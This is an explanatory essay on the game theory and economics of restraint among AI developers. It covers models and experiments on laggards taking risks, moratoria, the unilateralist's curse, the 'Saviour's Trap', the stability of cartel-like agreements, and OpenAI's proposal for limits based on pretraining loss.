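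A laggard might also stop racing without any agreement. Harris and Vickers showed in the 1980s, with models of patent races, that a firm far enough behind may give up or put in much less effort than the leader, because research costs money and only the winner gets the patent. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, call this the "hopeless laggard" effect and find that a laggard keeps going, however far behind it is, if each small advance pays for itself. AI companies can sell models that aren't the best, so most of them probably won't give up just because they can't win.

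### When the gamble is worth taking

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states racing to use a technology they don't fully understand. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has a fixed chance of rising one level each period. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its level. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race. Versions at the limit of a state's knowledge are more likely to cause a disaster than older ones, but a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and causes no disasters.

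The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get −1. These are the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues with 1 subtracted from each, so e is again the enmity between the rivals.

The laggard's choice is easier to see in a simplified version. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it causes a disaster with probability d, wins with probability w, and otherwise loses anyway. Deploying is better if

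e > d/(d + w).

With d = 20% and w = 30%, the laggard should gamble if e is above 0.4. If it is less capable and w is only 10%, e must be above 0.67. The gamble therefore appeals most to a laggard that is close enough to have a real chance of winning and that would hate to see its rival win.

The full model, in which a laggard can also hope to catch up by waiting, gives a similar answer. In one example with e = 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can afford to wait, and above 20% the leader can wait too. (These figures describe the safest equilibrium when there are several.)

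A capable laggard takes risks to catch up when enmity is high, so the shared danger falls if it succeeds and no longer needs to take them. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it holds back while it is behind, and the danger rises if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues suggest that the United Kingdom would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might. By the same reasoning, an American company that fears losing customers to OpenAI should be less reckless than a government that fears domination by a rival.

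### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

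| Your choice | Your points if the rival chooses Safe | Your points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

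These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins outright. Even in the 90% group, that player's chance of a setback is only 10%, and their expected score is about 99 points. A player who is sure to lose should choose Unsafe every time, since it earns 1.4 more points per round and losers can't have a setback. The rules therefore partly build in the "nothing to lose" argument.

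From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The 10% group took more risks than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Players' choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe in the race.

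Players who had just chosen Safe and had an average position in the race were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Their odds of switching were about 1.8 times as high, which is equivalent to going from a 50% chance to a 65% chance.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is much weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for each step they were behind, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, being further behind went with lower odds of choosing Unsafe again. Across all rounds, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices, although that could easily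 be chance. Fernández Domingos and Han also found these patterns only after their planned predictions had failed, so the effect of falling behind needs a new test.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how AI models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%. People averaged 56%, and they varied much more from player to player than most of the models did from race to race.

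Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, with two small OpenAI models as the players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as companies were added. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies, so the races can't isolate the effect of an extra rival. If everyone is careful, each company earns 0.33 points a round in a race of three, earns nothing in a race of four and loses 0.2 points in a race of five.

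Position affected GPT-5-nano's choices but barely affected GPT-5.4-nano's. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading, 30% in the middle and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's figures were 84%, 85% and 87%. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). That could be because companies get into the lead by choosing Unsafe. Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very bold raised the models' share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, a far larger effect than that of position.

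It's also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues quizzed one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

A laboratory game can show that a mechanism is plausible. In this one, people often responded to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even though the stakes were tiny. But players decided alone, with two minutes for each choice, whereas a company has a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect. Only the winner could suffer a setback in the game, but a real catastrophe would also hit developers that are behind, which gives them a reason to be careful that the players didn't have. Players also couldn't talk to each other or make a deal, so the experiments don't test whether people who are behind would accept one.

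### When would both sides prefer a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause or race. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

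When both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead, σ is technological uncertainty, and this e is the mathematical constant rather than enmity. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth a head start of 0.15. With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the laggard wins 27% of the time if both pause and 62% of the time if it alone races.

If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard prefers to pause as well when

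C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

The condition for the frontrunner is the same, with 1 − P in place of P. The table gives the lowest C at which each side pauses if the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1.

| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | Frontrunner, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
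| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Any | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

With a lead of 0.1 and C = 2, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, so the frontrunner races too. At C = 3, each side will pause if the other does, as in a stag hunt. At C = 5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard pauses too. With a lead of 0.2 and C = 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard takes advantage, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

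In this model, a laggard will therefore pause only if it fears catastrophe more than the frontrunner does, and the further behind it is, the more it must fear it. This is the opposite of the hopeless-laggard effect, in which a developer with almost no chance of winning gives up to save money. The model includes the danger of racing but no financial cost, so a laggard would save no money by giving up.

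Under the model's moratorium, both sides pause but one still goes on to win, more likely the frontrunner. Suppose instead that nobody wins during a mutual pause, and that this is worth 0.5 to each side. With a lead of 0.1, the value of C above which the laggard would agree to pause then falls from 2.8 to 0.3, while the frontrunner's threshold rises from 0.4 to 2.1. So which side is harder to persuade depends on whether the agreement stops the race or only makes it safer.

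### What a leader could offer

There is little public evidence of what developers that are behind would accept. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued against an American moratorium by pointing to Alibaba. The Chinese company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba made that plan when there was no agreement, and might change it if offered one.

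A developer that is behind might stop its own research in exchange for the leader's technology. In Stafford and Trager's proposal, the leader hands over one older advance for each new discovery it makes, which keeps the gap constant. The laggard saves the cost of research, the leader is sure to finish first, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. The proposal is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

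The leader objects to sharing its older advances because it would no longer have them to itself. When ordinary advances are valuable and the final prize is large, it will share only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing.

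Trading access for restraint is harder with AI than with nuclear power. A country can run reactors without being able to build a bomb, but a model that is good at writing software is also useful for building the next model. Chinese companies also already get some of the leaders' advances through distillation, so an offer of access is worth less to them. It would be worth more if American companies could prevent this copying.

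A leader can share safety methods without giving away much of its advantage, but doing so could make a laggard more willing to deploy. In the example from Stafford and colleagues with e = 0.3, if better methods cut the most powerful version's risk from 18% to 16%, the laggard would deploy instead of waiting, and the overall danger would rise.

A laggard has less reason to gamble if the loser gets a share of the winnings. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with a lead of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the laggard will join a pause at C = 1.7 rather than 2.8 if the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets. The model leaves out the cost to the leader, who would object to it, and the laggard might not believe the promise. Stafford and Trager point out that once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer needs to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader instead makes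 a single payment in advance, the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. Sharing technology avoids both problems by keeping the laggard able to return to the race. Courts could enforce a payment between two American companies, but probably not one between the US and China.

A developer that is behind might agree to limits that take effect only at the leader's present level, because it could catch up while the leader waits. This would answer the objection that a freeze keeps the laggard behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader sometimes chooses to wait for its rival. But if Chinese models are seven months behind, American companies would have to stop advancing for at least seven months.

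The leader's strongest reason to refuse is that its lead protects it against cheating. If a laggard breaks the agreement while it is seven months behind, the leader has time to notice and respond, whereas a laggard that cheats after catching up is ahead from the first day. The two sides could agree on unequal limits instead, as naval powers did with ratios of warships in the 1920s, but the laggard would have to agree to stay behind.

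## What happens when developers disagree about the danger?

Two developers in the same position can still make different choices about restraint. They may disagree about how likely a disaster is, how much risk is worth taking, or how long to wait for a gain.

### Belief, risk attitude and patience

Suppose a developer can release a model now, with a 20% chance of disaster, or spend a year making it completely safe. A safe release now is worth 10 and a disaster is worth 0. A safe release next year is worth 9, but the developer discounts a year's delay by 20%, so it counts this as 7.2 today. Releasing now is worth 8 on average, so it releases. Three other developers would wait, each for a different reason:

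- One believes the chance of disaster is 40%, so it expects only 6 from releasing now.
- One agrees on 20% but dislikes risk, and values each payoff by its square root. Releasing now is then worth 2.53 to it, and waiting 2.68.
- One agrees on 20% and doesn't mind risk, but discounts a year's delay by only 5%. Waiting is then worth 8.55.

All three behave the same way, so an outsider can't tell why each is waiting. Anyone who wants to persuade them needs to know the reason, because new test results could settle a disagreement about the 20% but not one about risk or delay. Unequal patience causes the most trouble in long-running agreements, such as cartels.

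Beliefs about the danger can also affect patience. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as extinction risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Differences in belief can cause harm even if every developer wants what is best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group in which any member can take a step that affects all of them. Each wants to act only if the step does more good than harm, but each misjudges its value by a random amount. The step happens if even one member thinks it is good, so the most optimistic member's judgment decides, and harmful steps happen too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's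 curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

Suppose a step is really worth −1, and each developer's error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer goes ahead if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. If N developers judge independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

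1 − 0.84^N.

The chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 0.58 with five developers and 0.82 with ten, even though each developer is just as careful. If going ahead also brings a private commercial gain of 0.5, the chance with five developers rises from 0.58 to 0.84.

The curse works in reverse when any member can block a step. If every developer must sign an agreement, the one that thinks least of it can block it, just as the most optimistic developer can undermine restraint when there is no agreement. If the agreement is really worth +1 and five developers must sign, there is a 58% chance that at least one will misjudge it and refuse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution.

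### Remedies

The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for members to share their evidence and reasoning, but people often still disagree afterwards. Members can also correct for the curse individually by asking what the step is probably worth if they are the most optimistic person in the group. If the true values of steps are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, members of a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1. If four developers follow this rule, the chance that at least one takes the −1 step falls from 50% to 9%, and the chance that at least one takes a step worth +1 is still 94%.

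The remaining remedy is for each developer to follow the group's decision, whatever it privately believes. A majority vote among five developers would approve the −1 step only 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the American biologists who agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

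It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take a step because they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired them. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build probably don't start companies to build it, so a vote among developers would leave many of them out. A developer might also vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result.

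Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that institutions often catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher can propose a doubtful drug because later trials will look for side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three categories.

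### When developers share the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that developers make independent errors, but they read much of the same research and run many of the same tests. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that real agents are unlikely to have independent information. The table shows how correlation between errors changes the chance that the −1 step goes ahead.

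| Correlation between developers' errors | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five may act alone | 58% | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| Any of ten may act alone | 82% | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Five act together, on their average estimate | 1% | 10% | 15% | 16% |

Correlation weakens the curse because an extra developer is less likely to bring a new mistake. At a correlation of 0.9, going from five developers to ten raises the risk by only four points. But correlation also makes comparing assessments less useful, because developers that share a mistake can't correct each other. A comment under *The unilateralist’s curse is mostly good* describes a population in which most people follow the same guru. Anyone who disagrees with him looks like a unilateralist, even though his followers' agreement adds little evidence to his own opinion.

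Nobody has measured how closely AI developers' judgments of the danger are correlated. The correlation is probably high for judgments based on published research and lower for those based on what each company learns from its own unreleased models, which makes sharing that private knowledge especially useful.

### Why caution can favour racing

In a stag hunt, a developer that dislikes risk may be more likely to race, because holding back is a gamble on what the others will do. In the toy example at the start, holding back yields 6.0 if the rival also holds back and 1.0 if the rival races. Racing yields 5.0 and 2.4 in the same two cases. A developer that cares only about its average payoff should hold back if it is at least 58% sure that its rival will. A developer that dislikes risk, and so values these payoffs by their square roots, must be at least 72% sure.

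Pease and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Playing It Safe*, call one action safer than another if people prefer it over a wider range of beliefs as they become more risk averse. When there are two possible situations and each action is better in one of them, the safer action is the one whose payoffs both fall between the other's. Racing is therefore safer here, since its payoffs of 2.4 and 5.0 both fall between the other action's payoffs of 1.0 and 6.0.

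*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies populations whose members keep adjusting their choices to what the others do. In the long run, sufficiently risk-averse members settle on the action with the better worst case, which is racing in the toy example, while sufficiently risk-seeking members settle on the equilibrium that gives everyone a higher payoff.

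However, these calculations treat the payoffs as certain, but in the toy example they are averages that include the chance of catastrophe. Racing alone yields 10 half the time and 0 the other half. If the developer is averse to that risk too, and values each final outcome at its square root, it should hold back even if it is only 23% sure that its rival will. Risk aversion therefore favours racing if a developer mainly fears being left behind, and restraint if it mainly fears catastrophe.

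In experiments, people's own risk attitudes seem to matter less than the theory suggests. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data on 970 people from eight earlier stag-hunt experiments. Three of the eight paid players in lottery tickets, which should make them indifferent to risk, but this had no consistent effect on how often they chose stag, the cooperative action, and no effect in a new experiment. People chose stag more often when it was worth choosing even if the other player was less likely to choose it. *Risk attitudes and the stag-hunt game* (Buyukboyaci, 2014) found that players' choices depended on their opponent's risk attitude but not on their own.

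*Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt* provides some evidence on the other side. In that study, risk-averse people seemed to choose even more cautiously when they were also responsible for another player. Company executives are responsible for many people, so their attitudes to risk may matter more than those of students playing for themselves.

Attitudes to risk also depend on what people compare an outcome with. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people tend to accept more risk when they think they are losing. Most would take a sure gain of 3,000 over an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but most would also take an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000, although that gamble is worse on average. A developer that compares itself with the leader may see restraint as a sure loss and prefer to gamble,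 even if its sales are growing. However, the laboratory race described earlier produced only weak evidence that falling behind had this effect.

### The Saviour's Trap

In the unilateralist's curse, it doesn't matter who takes the step, but AI developers often think it matters a great deal, because each trusts itself more than its rivals. Tan studies this in a model of two players, each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe, and whoever deployed it wins a prize V while the other player gets nothing. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe and both lose D.

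If both players' AI is equally safe, the size of D doesn't affect whether a player prefers to go first or second, because it would suffer the catastrophe either way. It prefers to go first if πV is greater than I. With I = 10 and π = 80%, it prefers to go first when the prize V is above 12.5.

Now suppose a player thinks its own AI is safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability π_rival. Going first rather than second is then worth

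π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If the player puts its own figure at 80% and its rival's at 70%, it will deploy for any prize above 6.25 when D is 50, and for any prize when D is 100. The players that fear catastrophe most therefore have the strongest reason to race, which Tan calls the Saviour's Trap.

The trap depends on the assumption that a rival will certainly deploy if the player doesn't. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r. The risk of catastrophe is then r × 30% if the player waits and 20% if the player deploys. When r is below two-thirds, waiting is less dangerous, so a larger D is a reason to hold back. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and a large enough danger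 can make mutual restraint stable.

Having more developers makes this assumption easier to satisfy. With one rival, the trap requires a 67% chance that the rival will deploy. With four equally unsafe rivals that decide independently, a 24% chance for each is enough, and with nine, 11% is enough. A developer can therefore expect most of its rivals to hold back and still conclude that it should go first.

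Another assumption is that the player judges its own safety correctly. If two developers each believe they are safer than the other, at least one is wrong. A developer that really is safer reduces the danger by going first, provided that it doesn't deploy much earlier as a result. In Tan's model, safety (π) improves with research time (t) according to π = 1 − e^(−λt). If λ is 0.2 a year, π is 80% after eight years and 63% after five. Deploying three years earlier would then lower safety by 17 points, more than a ten-point advantage over a rival could make up. Tan doesn't calculate how much earlier the trap would make anyone deploy.

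Tan proposes making the first developer to deploy legally liable and sharing the prize. When both players are equally safe, an equal split removes the reason to go first, but not the saviour premium. With V = 50, D = 100 and beliefs of 80% and 70%, a player still gains 2.5 by going first. Evidence about how safe each developer is would address the disagreement more directly, and outside evaluators with access to several companies could provide it.

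Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would speed up the race if players think they are safer than their rivals. But OpenAI paused training after incidents in August and September. The pause fits the model if the incidents made OpenAI less sure of its own safety, because that shrinks the premium. A disaster at a rival might still speed up the race, as Tan predicts.

### What company leaders say

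Tan gives three examples of leaders who justify racing as a way to stop others from getting there first. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his AI company as a counterweight to competitors he considered misaligned. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has described American, democratic AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Altman's argument is more about who would hold power than about technical safety, so better safety tests wouldn't address it.

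In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei backed a pause on the condition that every competitor joined. They were reasoning like players in a stag hunt, which suggests that a lack of trust was a bigger obstacle for them than disagreement about the danger.

Amodei wrote in a September essay that he feared AI agents could take over the internet, and in a November essay he called the risks potentially "very small". The two essays are consistent if he thinks the danger is large without precautions and small with them.

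On 30 November, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. A company could mean this and still race if it thought it was unlikely to lose control. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement included no estimate of that risk. Their companies would find it easier to agree on when to stop if each published its estimate of the danger and the level of risk at which it would stop.

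## What does the economics of cartels predict for a restraint agreement among AI firms?

Even developers that agree about the danger need a reason to keep their promises to each other. Members of a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to charge more or sell less, have the same problem. They face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and no court will enforce their deal, so it lasts only as long as every member prefers to keep it.

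### How patient the members must be

Suppose n firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If all charge the monopoly price, they share a profit of 1 per period, so each gets 1/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and makes a profit of almost 1 for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit after that.

Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a firm gives now to a profit in the next period. Keeping the agreement forever is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 1. A firm keeps the agreement if

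δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The critical discount factor is the least weight a firm can put on future profit and still do better by cooperating than by taking a one-time gain. It is 0.50 for two firms, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. It rises because each added member shrinks every firm's share of the cartel's profit, while the one-time profit from undercutting the others stays the same.

Firms may instead choose how much to produce, with the price falling in a straight line as total output rises. In convenient units, each cartel member earns C = 1/(4n), a defector earns D = (n + 1)²/(16n²) while the others hold back, and each firm earns N = 1/(n + 1)² after the cartel collapses. The critical discount factor is (D − C)/(D − N), which simplifies to

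(n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

With five firms, C is 0.050, D is 0.090 and N is 0.028, so the critical value is 0.64. The critical value is 0.53 with two firms and 0.75 with ten. It rises more slowly with the number of firms than it does under price competition, because a defector can't take the whole market. The price-competition model fits AI companies better if customers rush to whichever company has the best AI, and this one fits better if customers divide their business among several companies.

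Both formulas assume that the others respond after one period, so the length of a period is really the detection lag. If the lag is T years, the weight a firm gives to profits a year away must be at least the critical value raised to the power 1/T. Under price competition, this gives:

| Number of developers | Lag of 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
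| 5 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

An ordinary company that discounts a year's delay by 10% has a factor of 0.90, which is enough for most of the table. But AI developers may not expect the competition to last. If there is a 40% chance each year that somebody builds an AI that ends it, the factor falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Two developers can then tolerate a lag of about 13 months, five can tolerate four months, and ten only two. (In Fudenberg and Koh's race, too, hidden progress can undermine restraint.)

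### Unequal members

*Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2002) studies cartels whose members have different production capacities. Suppose customers want 100 units and five firms can make 24 each. A cartel member sells 20 and a defector sells 24. In a price war, a firm can still sell 4 at the monopoly price, since the other four can supply only 96. The critical discount factor is (24 − 20)/(24 − 4) = 0.20.

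Now suppose one firm can make 60 units and the other four can make 15 each. The cartel divides sales in proportion to capacity, so the large firm sells 50. It could sell 60 by defecting and still count on selling 40 in a price war. The critical discount factor rises to 0.50 because the small firms lack the capacity to punish the large one. Computing power is the closest equivalent to capacity for AI developers, so a company with half the industry's chips has little to fear from rivals that threaten to race in response.

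Unequal patience is easier to deal with, at least in theory. In *Collusion among Asymmetric Firms* (1989), Harrington shows that a cartel can keep an impatient member by giving it a larger share of the market. In the price-competition model, a firm with discount factor δ stays in the cartel if its share is at least 1 − δ. If two firms have discount factors of 0.4 and 0.7, an equal split fails because the impatient firm needs at least 60% of the market, but a split of 65 to 35 satisfies both. In general, suitable shares exist if the average discount factor of the n firms is at least 1 − 1/n.

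AI companies can't easily transfer customers to each other, so an impatient developer would probably want a looser limit instead. It might be impatient because it is short of money or thinks a decisive breakthrough is near. The agreement would then give the most freedom to the developer least inclined to wait, which is a poor way to reduce danger.

Baker (2002), in *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, argues that a single firm, which he calls a maverick, often limits how far an industry can coordinate. The maverick gains least from coordination, so the others can coordinate only as far as it will agree to. Suppose four developers would each accept a delay of up to a year, and a fifth would accept only two months. An agreement among all five could then last only two months, even if one of the first four were persuaded to accept two years.

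A promise that depends on every rival joining therefore takes effect only if the maverick is willing to join. Tech Trenches described Anthropic's conditional pledge in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a guess about the rivals, but one reluctant rival would be enough to keep the pledge from taking effect.

Firms outside the cartel, which economists call the fringe, can also weaken it by selling more when the cartel raises the price. If a cartel cuts its sales from 80 units to 60 and the fringe raises its sales from 20 to 30 in response, the fringe has replaced half of the cut. OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, pumped about half of the world's oil in 1973 but less than a third in 1985, partly because high prices had encouraged drilling elsewhere.

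Companies outside an AI agreement may expand less than those outside an ordinary cartel. An oil company can profit from OPEC's restraint without OPEC's help, but Chinese AI companies learn partly from the American models they are chasing, so an American slowdown could slow them too. ChinaTalk also expects that the revenue American companies lost by slowing down wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. It adds that each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a developer that gives up chips falls behind less than one might think. If each step takes ten times as much, for example, a developer that gives up half of its chips loses only about a third of a step. This makes outside companies less of a worry, but it also means that a modest cut in computing power would do little to slow AI down.

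### What real and laboratory cartels do

Experiments support the prediction that collusion is harder with more firms. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had groups of two to five people repeatedly choose how much to produce. Some pairs colluded. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate. Groups of four or five never colluded, and sometimes produced so much that they made hardly any profit.

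*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new experiments on 368 people. The earlier experiments didn't clearly show that three firms collude more than four. In the new ones, collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four.

These results concern tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate without talking. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) let some groups communicate and found that communication raised profits whatever the number of firms. It raised them most in medium-sized markets, and groups went on colluding after they could no longer talk. This is encouraging for three to five American developers, which are too many to rely on tacit collusion but can talk to each other. But the players in these experiments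 agreed on prices that everyone could see, which is much easier than agreeing on a pace of research.

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow 2006), a review of many earlier studies, puts the average lifespan of real cartels at about five years, though many collapse quickly and many others last more than a decade. The cartels had more difficulty with new competitors and with the need to renegotiate when conditions changed than with cheating, which rarely ended them.

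In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted. Cartels were more likely to break up when their members discounted the future more heavily, as the formulas predict. Cartels with a scheme for compensating members were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, which fits the simple theory badly, although a cartel that needs to retaliate may already be close to breaking up.

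Economists know most about the cartels that authorities caught, so the average lifespan of five years may be far from the true figure for cartels in general. The reasons cartels collapse are more useful for designing an AI agreement than how long they last on average. AI changes much faster than the vitamin or cement industries, so an agreement among AI firms would need a way to revise its limits every few months without renegotiating all its terms.

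### A quantity that everyone can see

Cartel members can respond to cheating only if they have something to measure, such as barrels or tonnes. An outsider can do the counting. In the European organic peroxides cartel, which ran from 1971 to 1999, the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand collected and checked members' sales figures in the later years. The European Commission fined the consultancy a symbolic €1,000 for helping the cartel.

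In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which they can measure. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this loss over text the model hasn't seen, and a lower loss means better predictions.

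Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached 0.91. A model at 0.76, or 47%, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

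Altman backed the idea and linked it to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed with Donald Trump in September. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A cartel that had agreed to restrict output, but not by how much, would still have to do most of its bargaining.

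Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system of pacing would have to make up for. He stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

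That omission could be serious. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz) reports that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. A loss limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss such progress. It also cited evidence that gains from pretraining might be stalling, which looks less likely now that OpenAI's loss has fallen steeply in 2026.

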